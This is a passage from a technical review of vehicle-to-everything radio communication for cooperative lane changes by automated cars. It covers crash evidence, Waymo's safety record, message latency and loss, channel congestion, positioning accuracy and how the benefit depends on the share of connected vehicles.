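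More completed lane changes also create more opportunities for a collision. At the success rates for 40 km/h, a connected vehicle completes about nine lane changes for each one a sensor-only vehicle completes. The risk in each lane change would have to fall by almost 90% for the total number of lane-change crashes to stay the same.

That calculation is biased slightly against the connected vehicle, because getting stuck is also risky. A car that stops at the end of a closed lane can be hit from behind, and it then has to pull out from a standstill into faster traffic. A full comparison would count every crash from the first warning of the roadworks until the car has passed them.

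Better information prevents a collision only when a car relying on its sensors alone would have changed lanes when it wasn't safe. To resolve the dispute, researchers most need to know how often modern automated vehicles would make this mistake, and they can't learn that from simulations that assume perfect sensors.

### What real crash records show

No crash statistics appear to exist for cooperative lane changes on public roads. McKinsey's *Driving the connected mobility shift*, an interview with an executive at the telecoms company Verizon, says V2X has spent two decades mostly in pilot zones and debates about standards.

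Connected-vehicle pilots have mostly sent warnings to human drivers. The pilot in Ipswich, Queensland, for example, developed the roadside messages that Hussain and colleagues later adapted for their automated car. These pilots can show whether the equipment works and whether drivers accept the warnings, but they are usually too small to measure any effect on crashes.

At the national average rate, a pilot with 3,000 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would have only about five crashes a year in which one of its cars was merging or changing lanes. If the warnings prevented a fifth of them, there would be one fewer crash a year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

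Official estimates of V2X benefits are also of little help with lane changes. When the US government proposed requiring V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks, a proposal it later withdrew, its leading examples were warnings about crossing traffic at intersections and oncoming traffic during left turns. In both cases, the other vehicle is often out of view until very late. Wang's figures for lane changes cover the crashes that a technology might address but include no estimate of how many V2X would prevent.

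Good crash records exist for blind-spot monitoring, an onboard alternative. Cicchino (2018), *Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes*, compared cars that had the system with cars of the same models that did not, using data from 26 US states between 2009 and 2015. Those with the system had 14% fewer lane-change crashes and 23% fewer lane-change crashes with injuries.

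The 14% figure is imprecise even with seven years of data, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 24%. Cicchino estimates that equipping every US vehicle with the technology could have prevented about 50,000 crashes in 2015, about a tenth of Wang's annual total.

Blind-spot monitoring relies on a human driver, who may miss the warning or react too late. A V2V lane-change warning would have the same weakness. Its main advantage over blind-spot monitoring is range, since it can report a fast car that is still far behind. Many new cars already monitor their blind spots, so V2V warnings should be judged by how many additional crashes they would prevent.

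At the average US crash rate, a simple comparison would need at least 2 billion miles of driving with the technology and 2 billion without it to distinguish the same 14% reduction from chance. It would need even more for automated vehicles that crash less often than human drivers.

### The argument that good sensors are enough

The best evidence that an automated vehicle can be safe without V2X comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. All three work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

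Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare because companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving their automated vehicles, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies also don't have to publish how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, so the study gives crash rates only for Waymo.

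To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes that met or may have met this standard. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

Sideswipes are the crash category closest to lane changes. Waymo vehicles had 0.18 per million miles, 77% fewer than human drivers' 0.77. Waymo's figure comes from only nine crashes, three of them with vehicles travelling in the opposite direction. The confidence interval for the reduction is 55% to 88%, so the true difference is uncertain but probably large.

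The study doesn't discuss V2X, but so few cars in these cities broadcast V2X messages that Waymo's low crash rate can hardly depend on them. Its vehicles must have avoided nearly all of these crashes using their own sensors.

This considerably reduces the number of crashes V2X could prevent. If every car had as few sideswipes relative to human drivers as Waymo's cars do, Wang's 503,000 crashes a year would fall to roughly 115,000 without V2X. The figure is only an illustration, because not all sideswipes are lane-change crashes and Waymo's streets are not typical of all US roads.

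Teoh and colleagues judged that someone else made the more important mistake in 54 of the 64 remaining crashes, and that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in the other 10. When someone else makes the main mistake, a radio in the Waymo car could help only if the other vehicle also had one or a roadside unit detected that vehicle.

Waymo's statements fit this argument, although they don't address V2X directly. In Fortune (2025), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard engineering, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" to ensure that the car has enough data in all conditions. Tesla relies on cameras alone, but it also puts the sensing in the car.

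Waymo also has staff who advise its cars remotely when a situation is ambiguous. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company said that the car can reject their suggestions and that its onboard system remains "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation." A company with this policy might use V2X messages as advice but would be unlikely to let a lane change depend on them.

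The evidence on lane changes has a large gap because it doesn't cover motorways, where approaching vehicles are fastest, rear sensors need the longest range and most of the simulations in this field take place. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use motorways during the study, and the researchers excluded motorways from the human figures too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

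Judging which incidents would have reached the police is also subjective, which matters particularly for sideswipes. Across all the companies with driverless or test vehicles, the researchers thought only 15 of 134 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction were or might have been serious enough to reach the police. A slightly stricter or looser reading of those reports could noticeably change the result.

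Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study. That would be enough to show whether the large difference in sideswipes has lasted, but measuring a modest change in lane-change crashes would take billions of miles.

Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers may not be the lowest achievable. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Sensors alone may be enough to beat that average and still leave crashes that shared information could prevent.

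### Hidden traffic and blocked merges

Supporters of V2X reply that even the best onboard sensors can't see past a truck, around a bend or over a crest. Roadworks can also move a lane away from where the car's map shows it.

V2X prevents a collision with a hidden motorcycle only if the car would otherwise treat the blocked area as empty. Better software could also prevent that collision by making the car wait. A car that already waits when its view is blocked loses time, but it avoids the motorcycle without V2X.

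The other scenario in the CHAD study illustrates this well, although it takes place at an intersection. A truck hid a pedestrian from an automated car that was about to cross, and the traffic signal sent a message that someone was there. Neither the connected nor the sensor-only car hit the pedestrian, but the sensor-only car had to brake harder. The message made it about 20% less likely that another vehicle would hit the automated car from behind.

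The simulated cars did not follow IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that sets out the minimum assumptions an automated vehicle should make about what other road users might do. If they had, Hussain and colleagues expect that the safety benefit of the messages would have shrunk or disappeared, because a car that already allows for a pedestrian behind the truck slows down in time without receiving a message.

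Reducing rear-end crashes is still the more promising route to a safety benefit. An automated car rarely runs into other vehicles, but it can't stop a driver behind from hitting it. In two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference.

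Early information could help here because a car that learns of a closed lane 500 m ahead can slow gently and merge while traffic is still moving, instead of braking at the barrier with a line of human drivers behind it. CHAD's connected vehicle merged earlier, and earlier still when its radio range was longer. But its more aggressive lane changes also caused harder braking, so this benefit would require a gentler strategy than the study's.

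Blocked merges are the stronger argument for V2X overall. At a lane closure in heavy traffic, a cautious sensor-only vehicle that merges successfully only one time in ten is of little use to its passengers and holds up everyone behind it. Its makers would be under pressure to have it merge more aggressively, and without better information it could do so only by accepting more risk.

V2X might then improve safety indirectly by letting a vehicle merge reliably without that extra risk. To test this, researchers would have to tune a sensor-only vehicle and a connected vehicle to complete the same share of lane changes, then compare their collisions and near misses. Most studies so far instead let the connected vehicle complete many more lane changes and find that neither vehicle crashes.

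## How delay, lost messages and crowded channels limit cooperation

V2X can help a vehicle merge only if the messages arrive while they are still accurate. In dense traffic, where vehicles most need others to make room, radio links tend to be worst because many vehicles share the channel and trucks block the signal.

### What the mobile network standard requires

ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) sets requirements for cooperative lane changes. 3GPP, which standardizes mobile phone networks, wrote the specification for its 4G and 5G systems. The requirements differ between lower levels of automation, where a human driver is mainly responsible for watching the road, and higher levels, where the automated system is.

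| Cooperative lane change | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|
| Message size | 300–400 bytes | 12,000 bytes |
| Maximum latency | 25 ms | 10 ms |
| Reliability | 90% | 99.99% |

Reliability here means the probability of delivering a message of a given size within a given time, so a message that arrives too late counts as a failure. The same specification allows 100 milliseconds for general data sharing between automated cars, but only 3 milliseconds for cars that have to align their paths in an emergency.

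These figures are targets for network designers. ETSI cites no experiment in which a lane change became unsafe when the delay reached 11 milliseconds. The specification dates from 2017, and its 2026 revision made only editorial corrections.

The 12,000-byte message is much larger than the maneuver messages in most studies. A planned path and a desired path with 30 points each together take up about 600 bytes. A system that sends only paths could therefore work with a much weaker link than the table suggests.

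### Position errors

The same specification requires mobile systems to support a relative lateral accuracy of 0.1 m between vehicles. Ordinary satellite positioning is typically off by a few meters, and by more where buildings or trucks block and reflect the signals. Correction data from a reference station can reduce the error to a few centimeters under an open sky, but this accuracy is hard to maintain in traffic.

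Positioning to within 0.1 m is difficult even for research vehicles. In *COOPERSCENE*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) equipped three cars and a roadside unit with lidar and gave the cars satellite receivers that use correction data. They also matched the lidar images to each other, but an alignment error of about 0.2 m remained in most frames. This error shows how well the lidar images fit together and isn't a direct measure of satellite accuracy. The matching also took place after the drive, whereas a car changing lanes needs its position immediately.

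Some uses of V2X need less accuracy. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows position errors of up to 1.5 m for several collision warnings, based on an SAE standard. A car in the center of a 3.5 m lane is 1.75 m from each edge, so an error of 1.5 m still places it in the correct lane. But if two neighboring cars each have an error of 1.5 m in opposite directions, their relative position is wrong by 3 m, almost a full lane width.

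Satellite receivers close together share some of their errors, and these cancel out when the cars compare positions. Errors from reflected signals usually don't cancel, because each car receives different reflections. The satellite positions that cars send each other are therefore accurate enough to find a slow lane several hundred meters ahead, but a car needs its own sensors to steer alongside another.

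### What a late message costs

A car at 33 m/s, or about 120 km/h, travels 3.3 m in 100 milliseconds. If a receiver treated a message of that age as current, it would place the car 3.3 m too far back. But the message contains a time stamp and the car's speed, so the receiver can estimate where the car is now. This estimate requires accurate clocks, and if the two cars' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, it will be off by 3.3 m.

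The remaining error comes from changes in speed that the receiver doesn't know about. If the sender starts to brake at a rate *a* immediately after measuring its position, the estimate is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. For braking at 6 m/s², the errors are:

| Age of the information | Error in position | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 cm | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 75 cm | 3 m/s |
| 1 s | 3 m | 6 m/s |
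| 2 s | 12 m | 12 m/s |

When information is ten times as old, the resulting position error can be a hundred times as large. A latency of 100 milliseconds therefore has little effect on the host vehicle's estimate of the surrounding traffic, but a second without an update can make a safe gap look larger than it is.

Delay has a larger effect if the car in front brakes to a standstill. Suppose the host has just moved in behind it, both cars are travelling at about 120 km/h, and the host learns of the braking only by radio. If both brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, but the host travels at full speed until the message arrives. It loses 3.3 m of its gap for every 100 milliseconds of delay, so cutting latency from 25 to 10 milliseconds saves 0.5 m. This saving matters mainly when something blocks the host's view of the car in front, because otherwise the host doesn't depend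 on the message.

In the 2024 reference design described earlier, the remote vehicle in a negotiated lane change starts to brake only after a request, a response and a confirmation. At a latency of 100 milliseconds, these three messages take at least 0.3 seconds. This leaves the remote vehicle less time to fall back, and each tenth of a second lost shrinks the gap by about 0.2 m. A moderately slow link would therefore prevent few negotiated lane changes.

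The host can also allow for old information by requiring more room. If the latest message from the car in front is a second old, the host can add 3 m for possible position error and a further margin for a possible difference in speed. It will then complete fewer lane changes but take no extra risk. If its software doesn't account for the message's age, the delay reduces safety.

### Several losses in a row

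When a message is lost, the host has to keep using the previous one. Wu and colleagues show that if a car sends a message every *T* seconds with latency *L*, and *k* messages in a row are lost, the host's information becomes at least *kT* + *L* seconds old. It can age by up to one more interval before the next message arrives. At ten messages a second and a latency of 25 milliseconds, five losses in a row leave the host with information 0.5 to 0.6 seconds old. In 0.6 seconds, unseen braking at 6 m/s² could put the host's estimate of the car's position off by more than a meter.

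If each message has a 90% chance of arriving and losses are independent, the probability of missing five particular messages in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. With a 60% chance, it is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01.

A car sends 50 messages during a 5-second lane change. The chance that at least five in a row are lost is about 0.04% if 90% of messages are delivered, but about 26% if only 60% are. A moderately lower average delivery rate can therefore leave the host vehicle without updates far more often.

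If losses are independent, sending a message four times raises the chance that at least one copy arrives from 90% to 99.99%, which matches the reliability required for higher automation. At ten messages a second, however, the fourth copy leaves 0.3 seconds after the first, far too late to meet the 10-millisecond limit.

On real roads, messages are often lost in groups, for example when a truck blocks the signal. With cellular V2X, two cars may also reserve the same transmission slots, and their messages can then interfere repeatedly until one of them chooses new slots. Channel congestion can also cause grouped losses because it lasts much longer than a single message.

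Suppose a link works perfectly except for one second in every ten. It delivers 90% of messages on average, but the chance that five messages in a row all fall within the outage is 6%, which is 6,000 times what it would be if losses were independent. The average packet delivery ratio is therefore a poor guide to safety. A better measure would be how often the host waits more than half a second for an update on a vehicle it is relying on.

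### How often to send a plan

Sending more messages makes up for some losses but also raises the channel load, which is the share of time the radio channel is occupied. At 6 Mbit/s, a maneuver message of 329 bytes takes about 0.44 milliseconds to send, not counting overhead. A car that sends ten a second occupies the channel 0.44% of the time, and 100 cars occupy it 44% of the time. At 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane, a six-lane motorway has 100 vehicles in less than 600 m. Digital signatures, which a later section covers, make each message longer.

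As the load on the channel rises, cars that can't detect each other's signals are more likely to transmit at the same time. A receiver between them may then get neither message.

Generation rules determine when a car sends a new maneuver message. Simulations published in 2023 compared a fixed rate of ten messages a second with two selective rules. Under both selective rules, a car sends a message as soon as it needs to ask for room or answer a request, but no more than once every 0.1 seconds. In the main version, it also sends a message whenever a second has passed without one.

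The first rule adds messages when there is a risk, which means the planned paths show that the car will draw level with a vehicle in its own or a neighboring lane within 3 seconds. The car then sends up to ten messages a second. The second rule adds a message when any point on the car's planned path has moved by more than 1.5 m since the last message. Because the lanes are 3.5 m wide, a new plan to change lanes always triggers a message.

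The simulations used the same kind of 5 km motorway as the negotiation studies, and every vehicle had a Wi-Fi-based radio. The table gives average channel load as a percentage.

| Vehicles per km per lane | Ten messages a second | Risk rule | Changed-plan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.5 → 28.3 | 14.3 → 14.2 | 4.7 → 4.7 |
| 20 | 50.0 → 36.5 | 38.4 → 34.2 | 7.9 → 8.0 |
| 30 | 61.5 → 36.5 | 55.9 → 36.5 | 10.2 → 10.2 |
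| 40 | 66.6 → 36.5 | 63.7 → 36.7 | 11.9 → 11.8 |

*Each pair gives the load without congestion control first and with the stricter kind of congestion control second.*

At 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the changed-plan rule cut the load to a sixth of what the fixed rate of ten messages a second produced. Vehicles sent only one message a second 95% of the time, and those that started a negotiation traveled no more slowly than at the fixed rate. The risk rule reduced the load much less in dense traffic, because vehicles there are nearly always close to drawing level with another vehicle.

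The changed-plan rule would probably save less on a real road, because a real planner may revise its speed constantly, while the simulated drivers behave predictably. The planned paths covered 10 seconds, so a change in acceleration of only 0.03 m/s², sustained for that time, moves the end of the path by 1.5 m.

Under this rule, if a car changes its plan and the message is lost, its neighbors may keep relying on the old plan for up to a second. Sending each changed plan two or three times would reduce this danger and add little to the load. The researchers also tested a maximum interval of 9 seconds, which cut the load further, to about 4%. With 10-second plans, however, losing one routine message could then leave a neighbor without a valid plan for 8 seconds.

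### When congestion control delays a negotiation

Congestion control limits how much each radio may send when the channel is busy. ETSI has standardized two kinds. Reactive control sets a permitted message rate for each range of channel load. Adaptive control gradually adjusts the rate to bring the load toward a target, which was 68% in these simulations. The table above shows that reactive control held the load to about 37%. At 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane, it did so by dropping more than 40% of the messages under both the fixed rate and the risk rule.

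The dropped messages can include requests and replies. In light traffic, the host received a changed path an average of about 100 milliseconds after the first request. The next table shows how much longer this took when density rose from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometer per lane.

| Congestion control | Ten messages a second | Risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | +12% |
| Adaptive | +54% | +40% |
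| Reactive | +172% | +171% |

Negotiation time did not increase with the changed-plan rule, because the channel never became busy enough for congestion control to matter. Sending fewer routine plans made negotiations faster, even though vehicles had older information about each other before negotiations began.

With the largest increase, agreement took about 0.27 seconds instead of 0.1. In the reference design, the extra time would shorten the gap by about a third of a meter, which is seldom enough to prevent a lane change. But this is an average, and a few negotiations may have taken much longer. The simulated vehicles also accepted every request.

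The channel apparently carried only maneuver messages. On a real road, the same cars might also send status and sensor-sharing messages on it, so congestion control would start at lower traffic densities. A radio could protect negotiations by dropping routine plans before it drops requests and replies. In the more recent negotiation simulations described above, where the channel was not crowded, lost messages caused almost no failures.

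### What radios achieved on the road

CooperScene provides measurements from real traffic. Wu and colleagues drove their three cars through intersections, motorway ramps and parking lots, with a roadside unit at one busy intersection. The cars and the roadside unit all used commercially available 4G V2X radios. In a test with sensor data reduced to fit the radio's capacity, the link lost 38.19% of packets, with a latency of 31.46 milliseconds and a data rate of 0.72 Mbit/s.

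These results don't meet even the requirements for lower automation, which allow a delay of 25 milliseconds and 10% message loss. At 0.72 Mbit/s, the 12,000-byte message for higher automation would take about 130 milliseconds to send, when the limit is 10. A 350-byte message would take about 4 milliseconds.

However, the 38% loss rate occurred when cars were sending sensor data, which is a much heavier load than occasional requests and replies. Shorter messages also arrive more reliably, as the Michigan highway tests of intent sharing showed. The 38% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many maneuver messages a car would lose, but it does show what can happen to them if they share a channel with large amounts of sensor data.

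In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, four stations were enough to crowd the channel. They tested methods in which cars exchange processed sensor data, which is far bulkier than the object lists in standard sensor-sharing messages, and scored how accurately each method detected other cars on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlimited network, increasing the number of partners from one to three raised the score of a method called V2VNet from 0.55 to 0.81. With the measured radio link, the same increase lowered its score from 0.43 to 0.32 because the extra data arrived too late. CoSDH, a method that sends far less data, improved from 0.57 to 0.75 over the measured link.

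CooperScene measures radio performance and the detection and prediction of other cars' movements. It doesn't test lane changes, so it can't show how many would fail.

### Driving with a degraded link

*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of message delay and loss in a driving simulation that included lane changes. In the system it tested, a roadside unit checks the planned paths of automated cars. If a path could lead to a collision, a missed stop signal or a standstill, the unit sends the car a safer one to follow instead. If no message arrives, the car follows its original path.

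The simulation covered 46 routes, of which 8 involved lane changes, 20 involved merging and 18 crossed intersections. The test of degraded links used one automated driving system, TCP, and disturbed only the messages from the roadside unit to the cars.

| Condition | Driving score (out of 100) | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No roadside help | 71.4 | 21 | 13 |
| Normal link | 92.4 | 2 | 1 |
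| 30% of messages lost | 90.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 250 ms delay | 90.0 | 5 | 3 |
| 500 ms delay | 83.1 | 6 | 6 |

*Other violations are missed stop signals, deadlocks between cars and unexplained stops.*

Even with a delay of half a second, the cars had far fewer collisions than they did without the roadside unit's help. The delay did more harm than losing 30% of the messages. The unit reassesses the scene at every time step, so a car that misses one corrected path can soon receive another, whereas with a constant delay every corrected path is out of date.

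This result is encouraging, but the messages from the cars to the roadside unit always arrived on time. In practice, the same truck could block messages in both directions, leaving the roadside unit to work from old plans. Wang and colleagues don't separate the degraded-link results by type of route, so it is unclear how the degraded link affected the eight lane-change routes.

They also measured computing times well above the 10-millisecond target. The roadside calculation took about 80 milliseconds on average when it had to intervene, and the fastest of the seven driving systems they tested took 169 milliseconds to plan one step. Faster planning could therefore save more time than a faster radio.

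Wu and colleagues looked for dangerous situations caused by faulty messages. LAST-V2X runs the same simulated traffic twice, once with degraded messages and once with perfect information. Failures that also occur with perfect information don't count. In 60 of 112 simulated scenes, the car made at least one decision while it had wrong information about the traffic or signals, but this caused a failure in only one scene.

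The researchers then wrote 50 scenarios with deliberate communication faults, and only 7 caused a failure at first. Most lost or delayed messages did no harm, because the software detected that its information was old or could manage without it. Recent but wrong information was more dangerous. After the researchers adjusted the timing and strength of the faults, 32 of the 50 scenarios produced failures. Much of this search used a simplified simulator, so the 32 cases show possible failures but don't indicate how often they would happen.

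The six applications in LAST-V2X advise or warn drivers about traffic signals, crossing traffic, oncoming traffic and cars braking ahead, but none involves a lane change. The warnings about cars ahead use information no more than 0.3 seconds old, and those about crossing and oncoming traffic use information no more than 0.5 seconds old. At ten messages a second, losing three in a row would exceed the first limit and losing five would exceed the second. A lane-change system could set a similar limit and not start a maneuver if the last message is older than that.

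Another of their experiments shows that a missing warning can lead to a collision. The first of three cars braked hard while out of the third car's radio range and hidden from it by the second car. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.5 seconds after the first, and there were no collisions in ten runs. Without the relay, the third car braked 3.5 seconds after the first and hit the car ahead in seven of ten runs.

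### When the cloud drives the car

Delay matters more when the car needs each message to control its speed. In *A Communication-Latency-Aware Co-Simulation Platform*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a motorway car that received its throttle and brake commands from a remote computer. They used delays taken from 5G measurements in China and Hungary, plus an abnormal case in which every delay was as long as the slowest 1% of those measured.

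In ordinary traffic, collisions were rare with every type of delay. In tests where other cars braked suddenly or cut in close ahead, normal delays still didn't increase collisions, but abnormal ones increased them markedly. Close cut-ins, in which the controlled car reached the same spot within a second, became 5% to 16% more frequent with normal delays and 21% more frequent with abnormal ones.

Normal delays mainly affected comfort. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the car's acceleration varied at the frequencies that bother passengers most. In ordinary traffic, this measure rose by 3.5% with the Chinese delays and 19% with the Hungarian ones. Abnormal delays raised it by 80%.

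The only lane changes in this study were other cars cutting in. The controlled car didn't negotiate for a gap, so the results provide little evidence about how delay affects agreements. The test was probably severe in one respect, since a car that negotiates by radio would normally control its own brakes.

In another respect, the test was too easy, because the simulation drew each delay independently of the one before, while real network problems can affect many messages in a row. The Chinese measurements also came from cars travelling at 40 km/h or less.

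### Lane changes through a mobile network

Vehicles that negotiate through a base station keep their messages off the direct radio channel. But each message uses the mobile network's radio capacity twice, on the way to the base station and on the way back down to the receiving vehicle. In between, it passes through the operator's network and often an application server, each of which adds delay.

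The requirements for higher automation are particularly demanding. Delivering a 12,000-byte message in 10 milliseconds takes an average of 9.6 Mbit/s during the transfer. If the radio uplink and downlink each had half of that time, and the rest of the network added no delay, each link would need 19.2 Mbit/s for a single message.

The total load depends mainly on how many cars are sending. ETSI sets no message rate for cooperative lane changes, but at ten messages a second, the rate used in the simulated negotiations, each car would send 0.96 Mbit/s. The 5 km motorway in the earlier simulations holds 750 vehicles at a density of 25 per kilometer per lane, and together they would send 720 Mbit/s. In its worst case, where three motorways meet, ETSI expects up to 4,300 cars per square kilometer, which would together send about 4 Gbit/s.

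The load would be far smaller if only negotiating cars sent such messages. With intent sharing, the simulated vehicles each made about eight attempts per hour, lasting at most 8 seconds each. On average, no more than 13 pairs of vehicles would be negotiating at once on the 5 km motorway, sending about 25 Mbit/s, or about 1.3 Mbit/s with 608-byte messages. Capacity is therefore a much greater problem for constantly sharing detailed plans than for occasional negotiations, although a blocked lane could cause many requests in one place.

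If the network forwards a separate copy of each plan to 20 nearby cars, it transmits 20 times as much data as it receives. Broadcasting one copy to all of them avoids this.

Neighboring cars may also use different mobile operators. The specification requires messages between these cars to work as well as messages between cars on the same operator, but they may take a longer path through the two networks.

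The specification also requires the network to warn applications before the quality of a connection drops. This could be very useful for lane changes, because a host vehicle that receives a warning can wait before asking for room. The specification doesn't define how to make these forecasts or how accurate they must be. In the reference design, a lane-change attempt can last up to 8 seconds, so the host would need at least that much notice. With less, it must be able to finish or abandon the lane change using its own sensors.

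## How the benefit depends on the share of connected vehicles

However reliable its radio link, a host vehicle cannot receive messages from a car in the next lane that has no radio. How often a host has this problem depends on the penetration rate and on whether it needs one particular vehicle to be connected or can use messages from any of several.

### The chance of finding a partner

Suppose a share *p* of vehicles have compatible radios and mix randomly with the rest. When a connected host tries to negotiate a lane change, the follower in the target lane also has a radio with probability *p*. For a host and follower picked at random from all traffic, the probability that both have one is *p*². If *p* is 10%, one connected host in ten finds a partner, but only 1% of all host-follower pairs can cooperate.

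The first figure matters most to someone deciding whether to buy a radio, and the second to a government that wants to improve traffic as a whole. The second grows faster as the penetration rate rises. An increase from 10% to 20% adds 3 percentage points to the share of pairs that can cooperate, while an increase from 80% to 90% adds 17.

Some lane changes need the cooperation of two other vehicles, for example when the leader in the target lane has to speed up while the follower slows down. If a share *p* of vehicles is connected, the probability that both are connected is *p*² when the vehicle changing lanes is already connected, and the probability that three vehicles picked at random are all connected is *p*³. At a penetration rate of 50%, these probabilities are 25% and 12.5%.

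A driver is much more likely to get a useful message when any nearby connected vehicle can send it. For example, a sensor-sharing message about a hidden motorcycle can come from any connected car that detects it. If *n* cars detect the motorcycle and a fraction *p* of vehicles are connected, the chance that at least one of the *n* has a radio is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Penetration rate | Connected host has a connected follower | Random host and follower are both connected | At least one of five nearby vehicles is connected |
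|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 99.8% |

*The third column also gives the chance that a connected host finds two particular partners.*

FORESEE, the lane-choice rule that uses speeds reported from up to 500 m ahead, falls between these cases. At 20 vehicles per kilometer per lane, each lane has ten vehicles in that stretch. At a penetration rate of 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten in a given lane reports its speed. The rule is based on the speed of the slowest vehicle, which may have no radio, but connected cars stuck behind it will report nearly the same speed. This may explain why vehicles in the study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues still sorted themselves by desired speed when only half of them used the rule.

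In practice, cars with radios don't mix randomly with the rest, because they are mostly newer models from a few manufacturers. This clustering raises the share of pairs that can cooperate. If 10% of a country's cars have radios and mix randomly with the rest, 1% of pairs can cooperate. But if they all drive in one half of the country, 20% of cars there have radios, so 4% of pairs there can cooperate, which averages 2% nationwide.

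### Braking warnings in mixed traffic

*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) compares radios with driver-assistance sensors at different shares of equipped vehicles. It studies emergency braking, which is simpler than a lane change. The simulated motorway was 5 km long with two lanes in each direction, 60 vehicles per kilometer and an average speed of 130 km/h. One vehicle suddenly braked at 9 m/s², and the researchers worked out which vehicles behind it would crash. In the baseline, no vehicle had sensors or a radio.

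People drove all the cars. Drivers took 2.5 seconds to react without a warning and 0.75 seconds with a warning from either technology. At 130 km/h, a car travels 63 m in the 1.75-second difference.

When few cars were equipped, sensors prevented more collisions than radios, because a sensor works even if no other car has one. Above about 20% of cars, radios prevented more. Halving the number of collisions required equipping 66% of cars with sensors alone, 55% with radios alone or 45% with both.

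Radios overtook sensors at a low penetration rate because a connected driver can use a warning from any of several cars ahead, even though only 4% of pairs of cars can exchange a warning when 20% of cars are connected. Suppose the first of three cars brakes and the second has neither sensors nor a radio. The third car's sensors can detect only the second car, which starts to brake after 2.5 seconds, so the third driver reacts after about 3.4 seconds. If the first and third cars have radios, the third driver reacts in less than 0.9 seconds. Braking earlier also gives unconnected drivers behind more time.

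The sensors in this study only warned the driver. Many cars can also brake automatically, which would make sensors more effective than the simulation suggests.

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues also considered a more realistic future in which sensors are far more common than radios. They cite an estimate that over 30% of the world's vehicles already have driver-assistance systems. In this case, radios added significantly to the benefit once about 20% to 30% of vehicles had them.

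A negotiated lane change would probably need a higher share of connected vehicles than a braking warning does. One warning can help every connected car behind, whereas a request for room needs an answer from a car in the right place. Vehicles crossing paths at an intersection may be a closer comparison, because there too the danger comes from one particular vehicle. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues cite an earlier intersection study in which collisions fell by more than 20% only when every vehicle had a radio.

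### Changing lanes to find a partner

A connected car can also change lanes to follow another connected vehicle. In *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated automated cars that do this. A car that receives its leader's acceleration by radio can follow more smoothly than one that has to measure it.

The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with 100 vehicles and lasting 20 minutes. They based the traffic on recordings of an uncongested Los Angeles motorway. The share of connected vehicles ranged from 2% to 80%, and people drove half of the connected vehicles. The baseline was an automated car with ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance using only its own sensors.

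In the simplest version, an automated car cooperated only if the vehicle directly ahead was connected. In the second, it could also use messages from a connected vehicle two places ahead, with an unconnected one in between. When 10% of vehicles were connected, cars used cooperative control 9.5% of the time in the first version and 18.2% in the second. These figures are close to the probability that the vehicle directly ahead is connected (10%) and the probability that at least one of the next two is (19%).

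Lane changes made a much larger difference. When only 6% of vehicles were connected, cars that could change lanes used cooperative control about 35% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those that couldn't. A car that can change lanes keeps searching until it finds a connected vehicle to follow, then stays behind it.

With these lane changes, the automated cars' ride and fuel use improved noticeably once the penetration rate reached 6%. Without the lane changes, the threshold was 10% for cars that could use a vehicle two places ahead and 40% for the simplest version. Above 60%, the extra lane changes could disturb other traffic and cancel some of the gains.

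The low threshold applies to following a connected vehicle, not to negotiating with one. Mu and colleagues did not model cooperation during the lane change, so the car had to find a gap without other vehicles making room for it. The simulated human drivers also never changed lanes, which made it easier for a car to keep following the same connected vehicle. The researchers measured spacing, comfort, fuel use and speed, but not collisions.

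Unlike most simulations, theirs included the task of matching each message to the vehicle that sent it. A car does this by comparing the satellite position in the message with its own radar measurements. Matching took 4.5 seconds on average, and the software mistook about 6% of connected vehicles for unconnected ones. The fast follower in the earlier example draws level with the host in 5 seconds, so if identifying it took 4.5 seconds, the host would have almost no time left to negotiate.

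### Ways around a low share

Sensor-sharing messages help most by filling in missing information, because any connected car nearby can report an unconnected follower to the host. The follower still can't agree to make room, so sensor sharing helps a host judge an existing gap at a much lower share of connected vehicles than the host needs before it can count on others to open one.

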